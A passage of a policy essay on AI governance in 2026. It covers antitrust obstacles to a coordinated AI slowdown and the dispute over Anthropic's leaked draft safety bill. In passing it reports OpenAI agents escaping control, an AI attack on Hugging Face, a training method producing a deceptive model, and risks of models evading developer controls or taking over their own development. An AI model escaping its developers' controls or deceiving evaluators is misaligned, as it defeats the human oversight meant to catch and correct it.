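The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, which is lawful even when competitors ask together. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railroads had not broken the Sherman Act by campaigning together for laws that would hurt truckers, whose rivalry with the railroads Stigler also studied. AI companies may therefore lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, but a private agreement to slow down could be illegal. Felstead considers a law requiring the slowdown the cleanest solution,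 since a company that obeys a legal order is not conspiring with anyone. Antitrust law thus gives companies that sincerely want a joint slowdown a reason to ask for regulation, and their critics call such requests regulatory capture.

### What each exemption would cover

Companies can already cooperate on a good deal of safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators. He also describes two laws that Congress could build on. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research from the per se rule and limits damages to the actual loss. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts sharing information about cyber threats from antitrust law altogether.

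In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a bill on sharing threat information. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) backed a bill of this kind, so that antitrust law would not deter legitimate work on security risks.

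Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

| Law or proposal | What it protects | Does it cover a joint slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Research and Production Act | Joint research | No, it excludes limits on output |
| Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Exchanges about cyber threats and defences | No |
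| Banks–Schiff bill | Sharing threat information | No |
| Waiver in Amodei's essay | Certain safety conversations | The conversations, at least |
| Request described by Law360 | A coordinated slowdown | Yes |

The arrangements in the last two rows are very different. Under a waiver for conversations, engineers at Google could warn Anthropic that a training method had produced a deceptive model, while an exemption for a slowdown would let executives decide together how long customers wait for a better model. Amodei's word "narrow" describes the waiver well, but his plan needs something closer to the slowdown exemption if the companies are to set the limits themselves.

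Common technical standards, which OpenAI wanted the United States to lead, may need no exemption. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) suggested that a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under current law. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it would challenge a particular plan. Such a letter would reassure a company but would not stop a private lawsuit like *Buist*.

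### "So you can form a cartel"

David Sacks answered within a day. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He also told them to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be set aside "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause.

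Sacks's advice is lawful only if each company decides alone. An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI not to build something would violate Section 1. But he was right that a company can slow down without permission. OpenAI paused its training after the July attack, and Fortune reported in late September that it was pausing a second time after its agents escaped again. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic later disclosed a training delay of its own. Evidently, companies can pause briefly even while they are racing each other.

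His complaint about product liability does not fit the companies' proposals well, because Anthropic's June framework and OpenAI's blueprint both left developers liable for harm. Liability also cannot fully deter a company from risking a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, an objection one reader raised to Anthropic's changes to SB 1047.

Sacks also questioned whether METR was independent. METR had investigated the Hugging Face attack and published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, which is some evidence that it can criticise a leading laboratory. Its lack of authority may be the bigger problem. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. A company that invites METR in can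 presumably also ask it to leave. Amodei answers that governments should make access compulsory, but this would solve the problem only if they also penalised companies for what the evaluators found.

Opponents of big technology companies reached a conclusion close to Sacks's. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose government-supervised talks instead. The journalist Timothy Noah wants regulation that the companies do not write. In a September 16 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to have "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards.

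The Trump administration was also critical, dismissing the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to build a barrier to entry. Like the Fable shutdown, this response suggests that the companies had not captured the federal government.

Critics could also point to the timing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race down. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays ahead, much as the tobacco act's advertising limits were supposed to protect Marlboro. But Altman and Musk welcomed the plan too, and a company that is behind has less reason to keep the ranking fixed.

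### The same table for a slowdown and a cartel

Sacks's advice to slow down unilaterally has a problem that Axios compares to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives invented scores for how well each does, with A's score first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

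A scores one point more by racing, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both race and score 2, although both would prefer 3. A company that follows Sacks's advice while its competitor races scores 1.

A penalty can change this. If evaluators catch a cheating company with probability q and the penalty is F, keeping the promise pays when

4 − q × F < 3

which means that q × F must be greater than 1. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty has to be worth more than 2 points. Embedded evaluators raise q, but F has to come from a contract or a law, and the contract is what antitrust law may forbid.

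Anthropic's own statements point to a milder problem. In June its research institute wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. A company that means this would rather slow down with its competitors than race past them, so its score for racing alone must be below 3. Say it is 2.5. If p is the chance that the other company slows down, slowing down is the better choice when

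3p + 1(1 − p) > 2.5p + 2(1 − p)

or when p is above two thirds. Evaluators who published what each company was doing might raise p that far without any promise to limit output. On Anthropic's account of itself, then, verification might be enough, and the case for an exemption is weaker than Amodei suggested. It is much stronger if his competitors' scores look like the first table. Nobody outside those companies knows, and a court might infer an agreement from parallel pauses and shared reports anyway.

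The first table also describes price fixing. Every score can stay the same if "slows down" becomes "keeps prices high" and "races" becomes "cuts prices". Two cement makers would both earn more at high prices, but each can gain by undercutting the other, and each loses customers if it alone keeps its price high. An agreement to keep prices high would solve their problem, but Congress banned such agreements because they harm buyers, whom the table leaves out.

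Customers and the public are missing from the AI version as well. Each company gains a point when both slow down, but the table does not show where the point comes from. Part of it may come from a lower risk of catastrophe, which benefits everyone, and part from the money companies save by competing less. At its recent rate of spending, Anthropic would save about $1 billion a quarter under an agreement that let each company buy 10% less computing, while its subscribers would wait longer for better models. The coordination problem is a good answer to Sacks's advice, but not to his charge that the companies want a cartel.

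### Telling a safety agreement from a cartel

The best way to tell a safety measure from a limit on competition is to look at what it restricts. A rule against letting AI systems design their successors without human checks targets a particular danger, and companies could still compete on price, reliability and everything else. A cap on the number of new models a year would reduce competition whether or not any model was dangerous. Felstead's suggested amendment to the research act would permit limits on output only if they were temporary, open to review and demonstrably linked to reducing a risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous ability.

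Supervision matters because the companies know far more than anyone else about which limits would hurt them. Without it, they could choose a limit that none of them would reach, or one that restricted only a fast-growing competitor. Officials who attend the talks, publish the terms and can end the agreement would make this harder. However, the Fable shutdown shows the risk of relying on officials' discretion.

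Who joins an agreement affects both safety and competition. An agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would leave out Meta, the Chinese laboratories and any newcomer. The agreement would be a barrier to entry if outsiders had to obey limits they had no part in setting, but they would catch up if they were exempt. If the three companies had halved their pace while Moonshot kept its own, Moonshot's three-month gap would have closed in six months. Moonshot might also have slowed, since it would have had weaker American models to learn from. Amodei wants to keep the lead with chip controls, so his plan for a slowdown depends partly on a policy that also protects Anthropic from competition.

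Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had withdrawn their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and they opened a public inquiry on such cooperation in 2026. One expert recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another warned that once regulators accept safety as an excuse for suppressing competition, they will have trouble refusing other worthy causes. The Chamber published a selection of anonymous comments without saying how many experts held each view, so the selection is better evidence of the arguments than of the balance of opinion.

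### The position in early December

In mid-November, the antitrust experts were still debating an exemption, and the Banks–Schiff approach would not have permitted a joint slowdown anyway. Meanwhile, the company talks, which Lehane had confirmed, had led to more visible progress on evaluators than on slowing development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry.

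In that second essay, published on November 30, Amodei outlined a federal law that would require pacing, risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, did not include pacing. A legal pacing requirement would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because Congress, not the companies, would set the limits.

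Amodei also wrote that states should be free to go further than the federal law in most areas, and repeated that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but rejects the reasoning behind Anthropic's race to the top. He argues that by staying in the lead, Anthropic pulls its competitors toward better safety practices but also makes them race harder toward superintelligence. He thinks the better practices don't justify the faster race if even the best ones are still inadequate, as he believes they are.

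Congress had given Amodei little encouragement by then. On December 1, Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

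## Anthropic's leaked draft bill of October 2026

While Amodei was publicly calling for mandatory testing and a slower pace, Anthropic's representatives were showing a confidential draft bill to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the text and published it on October 16. The bill would have let a court stop a dangerous model, but on such strict terms that safety advocates who had often sided with Anthropic opposed it. David Sacks also attacked the bill because he thought it would regulate too many companies.

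### How a court could stop a model

The 37-page draft was unfinished. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it had three possible titles, an empty findings section, and blanks or brackets where the penalties should be. The text did not name Anthropic, but a spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

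The draft bill would have required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and hire outside evaluators. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each company and its models every 180 days. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Stopping a model would have taken several steps:

1. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
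2. The department would take its own case to the federal district court in Washington.
3. It would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.
4. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public.
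5. If the department won, the court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) also reports that no other federal agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

The word "imminent" matters more than the numbers. If p is the chance of a disaster, D the damage and S the cost of a suspension, then suspending a model is worthwhile when

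p × D > S

If a model brought in half of Anthropic's $65 billion in annualized revenue, suspending it for 45 days would cost about $4 billion in sales. If the disaster would do $400 billion in damage, suspension is worthwhile once the risk passes 1%. The true break-even point is lower, because many customers could switch to another model and lost sales therefore overstate the harm from suspension. But a judge might well decide that a 1% chance is not an imminent risk.

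### The draft beside two other proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House in July. The bill would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. OpenAI endorsed it in September.

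The table compares the draft with that bill and Anthropic's June framework. Its sources are Rijo, a summary of the FRONTIER Act by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), and Hashim's critique, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026).

| | June framework | October draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Financial test | $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | $500 million in revenue, apparently for the upper of two tiers | AI development spending over three years, for the higher tiers |
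| Evaluators | Independent, with ratings and random assignment as options | Registered with the Commerce Department, but able to certify themselves | Must meet standards or licensing requirements |
| Blocking a model | Several grounds, including a missing evaluation or a significant risk of catastrophe | Only a federal court, and only for an imminent risk | No ban on suspensions by state legislatures or courts |
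| State laws | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong, and only on the same functions | Overrides rules on safety disclosure, incident reports and evaluations, and bars states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | Overrides frontier safety laws such as SB 53 but not child-safety laws |

The draft used some of the most cautious options in the June framework, which had already suggested that lawmakers could make the agency go to court and had listed limits on the agency's discretion. But the framework also allowed for action against a company that skipped its evaluation or used an unqualified evaluator. Under the draft, such a company might face a fine, but the government could not block its model for either reason.

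The list of dangers also became shorter. 陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, points out that the June framework named automated research as a fourth risk, while the draft allowed only three risks to lead to a suspension. Hashim does credit the draft with addressing automated research elsewhere and with having better provisions on companies' security than the FRONTIER Act.

### Sacks and the computation threshold

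Sacks wrote on X on October 17 that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He argued that the draft as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30, the day Amodei's second essay on pacing came out, Sacks said the threshold was about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP used to train the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

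He was right that 10^25 FLOP will not stay expensive. California's SB 1047 paired 10^26 FLOP with a cost of $100 million in 2024, which implies roughly $10 million for 10^25. If that price halves every two years, a company with a training budget of B million dollars can afford 10^25 FLOP after

t = 2 × log₂(10 / B) years

For a budget of $1 million, t is about 6.6 years, so a great many startups could cross the threshold in the early 2030s.

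Most of these startups would still be far below $500 million in revenue, and the draft kept that test. The June framework also had an alternative test, $1 billion in research spending, which covered rich laboratories with little revenue. Dropping that test would exempt more companies, so keeping it would not have protected startups further.

But the draft protected startups less than the June framework did. Under the framework, a company that met neither financial test had no duties. The draft defined a frontier developer as anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model above 10^25 FLOP, whatever the developer's revenue. The revenue test seems to have defined only the upper tier. Duties as light as those in SB 53's lower tier would do a startup little harm. Still, SB 53 imposes them only above 10^26 FLOP, and Sacks could fairly ask why a federal law should start at a tenth of that.

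A drafting problem also supports his prediction. The draft counted computation from the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modification". A startup that adapts Moonshot's Kimi K3 might do 0.1% of the total computation itself, but under this wording someone could argue that it had trained a frontier model. Many startups build on open-weight models, so the ambiguity could affect a large part of Silicon Valley. The FRONTIER Act also counts later modifications, but only substantial ones, and its threshold is ten times higher.

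Congress could fix both problems with a few words, by counting only a company's own computation and raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Neither change would do much harm to safety in late 2026, because 10^25 FLOP is less computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

### The safety advocates' complaint

The critics on the other side were mostly people Anthropic had worked with or supported. Nathan Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". His organisation, Encode, had sponsored SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. Hashim also cites criticism from Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, whose run for Congress had support from a network Anthropic helped fund. Neither had an obvious commercial reason to attack the company, so their objections deserve more weight than a competitor's.

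Critics objected first to the evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had described the same danger in June as evaluator shopping and suggested remedies. The draft's ban on fees that depend on the result does not remove the danger. An evaluator that charges $2 million per review could lose about $4 million a year by writing a strict report, because the company can hire someone else next time.

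The draft would also have barred the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so addressing a new danger would have required a new act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can develop.

Calvin's most serious charge was that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model. He noted that the draft required the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but did not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The list of those the court had to consider included "the public", but only for harm the order might cause them.

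Comparing the draft with existing law supports Calvin, at least for the states. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI asks a state court to order changes in how the company tests its models. Anthropic's draft was written to stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Under the draft, California might still have been free to seek penalties, but a judge might have lacked the power to halt a model until OpenAI could contain it.

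Hashim attributes all this to Anthropic's business interests, especially a wish to protect itself after the administration acted against it twice. The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 makes this explanation plausible. But a limit on officials' power would protect OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic, so this part of the draft is explained by corrosive capture and not by raising rivals' costs.

### Cimino's defence

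Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied on X that weekend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply at length and answers it point by point.

Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion directly from California law. The numbers do come from that law, SB 53, but it uses them to define the risks that a company's safety framework has to address, so a high threshold only reduces what the framework must cover. The draft made them part of what the government had to prove before it could act, and added a requirement that the risk be imminent. 陈 observes that no publicly known AI accident, including the July attack on Hugging Face, would have qualified. Cimino conceded that it was probably time to look at the thresholds again.

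Cimino wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent dangers at work, but he also wanted a meaningful standard of proof because the blocking power could be abused. He agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody uses the power. Mowshowitz replied that American workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary order without notifying the employer. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards, and to let the developer challenge the decision quickly in court.

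Mowshowitz's argument is stronger where the harm is irreversible, as in an epidemic, because a court can later restore a wrongly suspended model. Anthropic's concern about abuse is also reasonable, and the Fable episode is good evidence for it. A suspension that lapsed unless a judge confirmed it within a few days would address both concerns.

Cimino also said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers alone. If so, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have repeated his June letter under the new law, and Anthropic would have gained little protection from the kind of action that had hurt it. The provision that no other agency may suspend a model contradicts Cimino's account for every department except Commerce. Anthropic wanted a clear procedure and should have resolved this conflict before sending the text to Congress.

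Anthropic made its largest concession on state law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Cimino called the preemption language "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The new version would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. Cimino defended the principle of preemption by citing nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, where federal law also overrides state law. He added that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law unless it also limits state or federal regulation. That is probably correct, and it explains why a draft might include some preemption, but not why the preemption in Anthropic's first draft went further than the FRONTIER Act's.

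### Amodei had not read it

Amodei gave his own account on December 7 in a long reply to a critic on X, which 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026) translates in full. He wrote that some congressional offices had asked to see the June framework in legal language, and that he had told his staff to go ahead to show that Anthropic was serious. He took responsibility for two mistakes, saying that the staff should not have packaged the text so that it looked like a complete bill and that the language on preemption was too broad.

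He had not read the draft. He said it was never a major effort to pass a law, and contrasted it with SB 1047 in 2024, on which he had spent many hours a day for several weeks and for which he had written much of Anthropic's letter to the legislature. He said the draft was only one small part of a long process, and not even the starting point for negotiations over AI safety law in 2027.

The blanks and the three titles fit this account. The spokesperson's statement in October fits it less well, because a company does not usually urge Congress to act on a text it considers less than a first draft. The date of the last edit, September 29, also fits less well, because Amodei had warned more than two weeks earlier that a swarm of AI agents might soon take over the internet. He answers that the staff were working on the pacing proposals separately, and that these took longer because the ideas were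 new.

The chief executive had not read the draft, which weakens the claim that he personally set out to protect Anthropic's profits but does little to defend the company. Carpenter and Moss ask about the industry's intent, and a company can pursue its interests through its lobbyists and lawyers without its chief executive checking each clause. The episode suggests how this can happen without a plan, because lawyers whose job is to protect a client will tend to write narrow triggers and broad immunity unless told not to.

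Amodei defended the use of courts, arguing that an agency with unlimited power to block models may never have to follow a rigorous procedure and can end up approving them too easily. In his view, an agency that must justify its decisions to a judge has to work carefully, so a rule that sounds lenient may be stricter in practice. The Federal Aviation Administration's record partly supports his argument, since the agency had sweeping power over new aircraft and still let Boeing's employees do much of the 737 MAX's certification.

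But under Anthropic's draft, a model would stay on sale unless the Commerce Department sued and won, so an overworked or friendly department could allow it by doing nothing. Having to justify its decisions makes an agency more careful when it acts, and perhaps less willing to act.

In the same post, Amodei wrote that during the fight over SB 1047 he had read public choice economics, the study of how private interests shape government, to see whether the accusation of regulatory capture held up. He concluded that capture is real in some industries, but that the way critics apply the idea to AI regulation makes essentially no sense. The leaked draft does little to support that conclusion. Critics who say Anthropic wants to crush startups overstate their case, but influence that weakens rules is also capture, and Calvin and Hashim were describing that kind.

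### Evaluations as a substitute for rules

Yew and Judge had described a related pattern a year earlier in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025). They argue that techniques companies present as protecting the public can also help those companies influence the law. Some help a company avoid existing rules. Encryption and synthetic data, for example, may let it claim that privacy law does not apply to its activities. Others help change what regulators ask for. If a company develops the evaluations and alignment methods that everyone uses, officials may come to rely on standards that the industry controls.

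The draft's evaluators fit the second pattern fairly well. The companies would have chosen and paid them, they could have certified themselves, and no official could have told them what to test. States would have lost the power to impose their own evaluations. The draft departs from the pattern by making evaluations compulsory, whereas Yew and Judge are mainly concerned with voluntary standards and self-governance. Their paper also identifies what safety techniques can do for a company, but this does not show that a particular company adopted them for that purpose. Anthropic published its first safety framework when no American law on frontier models was in prospect, so avoiding such a law is unlikely to have been its only reason.

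### The statement of November 18

A month after the leak, more than a thousand people began signing a statement, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause even if other companies did not. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

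The signatories included both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so the signatures are weak evidence of agreement about policy. Someone who opposes all AI regulation has a reason to embarrass the company that lobbies for it. The safety researchers' complaint is about the company's conduct rather than any bill, and a company could be reckless in its own laboratory while asking for good laws.

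Amodei's December post does not mention the statement, but in it he complains that Anthropic has faced hostility from both sides since 2024. That year, safety advocates attacked the company for seeking amendments to SB 1047, and an investor sent what Amodei described as extreme, mafia-style threats because the company had not opposed the bill outright. He thinks many advocates misjudged what could pass and, by pushing too strong a bill, helped unite the opponents who then spent 2025 and 2026 fighting regulation.

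### A leader asking for less than a bill already before Congress

The race to the top is supposed to give the leading company influence that it uses to obtain stronger rules. In October 2026 Anthropic had one of the best models in the world and access to congressional offices that had asked for its advice, and the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed the public. The draft bill Anthropic offered those offices was weaker on evaluators than a bill that members of both parties had already introduced. OpenAI, which had caused the alarm, had endorsed the bipartisan bill the month before.

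This is strong evidence against the theory, though it would be stronger if the draft had been Anthropic's only request. Amodei says that SB 53 made it possible to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that Anthropic played a key part in passing the Illinois law, which he considers the strongest in the country. The company's support for independent testing in Massachusetts, where OpenAI backed a version of the bill without it, fits that account. Anthropic seems to have asked for more in some states than its staff did in Washington.

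The draft was a large improvement on the federal bills Anthropic was used to fighting, which would have overridden state laws and put nothing in their place. Amodei wrote that 2026 was the first time a federal law looked as if it might do more good than harm. But the draft was a step back from the FRONTIER Act, which by October was the proposal that mattered. Mowshowitz adds that lawmakers treat such a text as a template. If they expect the most safety-minded company to ask for the most, its draft can become the upper limit of what they consider, and bargaining with other companies will then weaken the result further.

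Outside critics did more than competition to change Anthropic's position. Cimino promised the revisions within days of the backlash, and Amodei's second essay on pacing, six weeks after the leak, asked for embedded evaluators and for federal rules that states could exceed. In his December post he committed Anthropic to supporting bills or proposing amendments based on how well the bills match that essay. He was unsure whether the company would draft legislation again, and thought an informal framework for members of Congress to borrow from might work better. Such a framework would be harder to leak as a finished bill, but it would also give the public less exact language to compare with what Anthropic says it wants.
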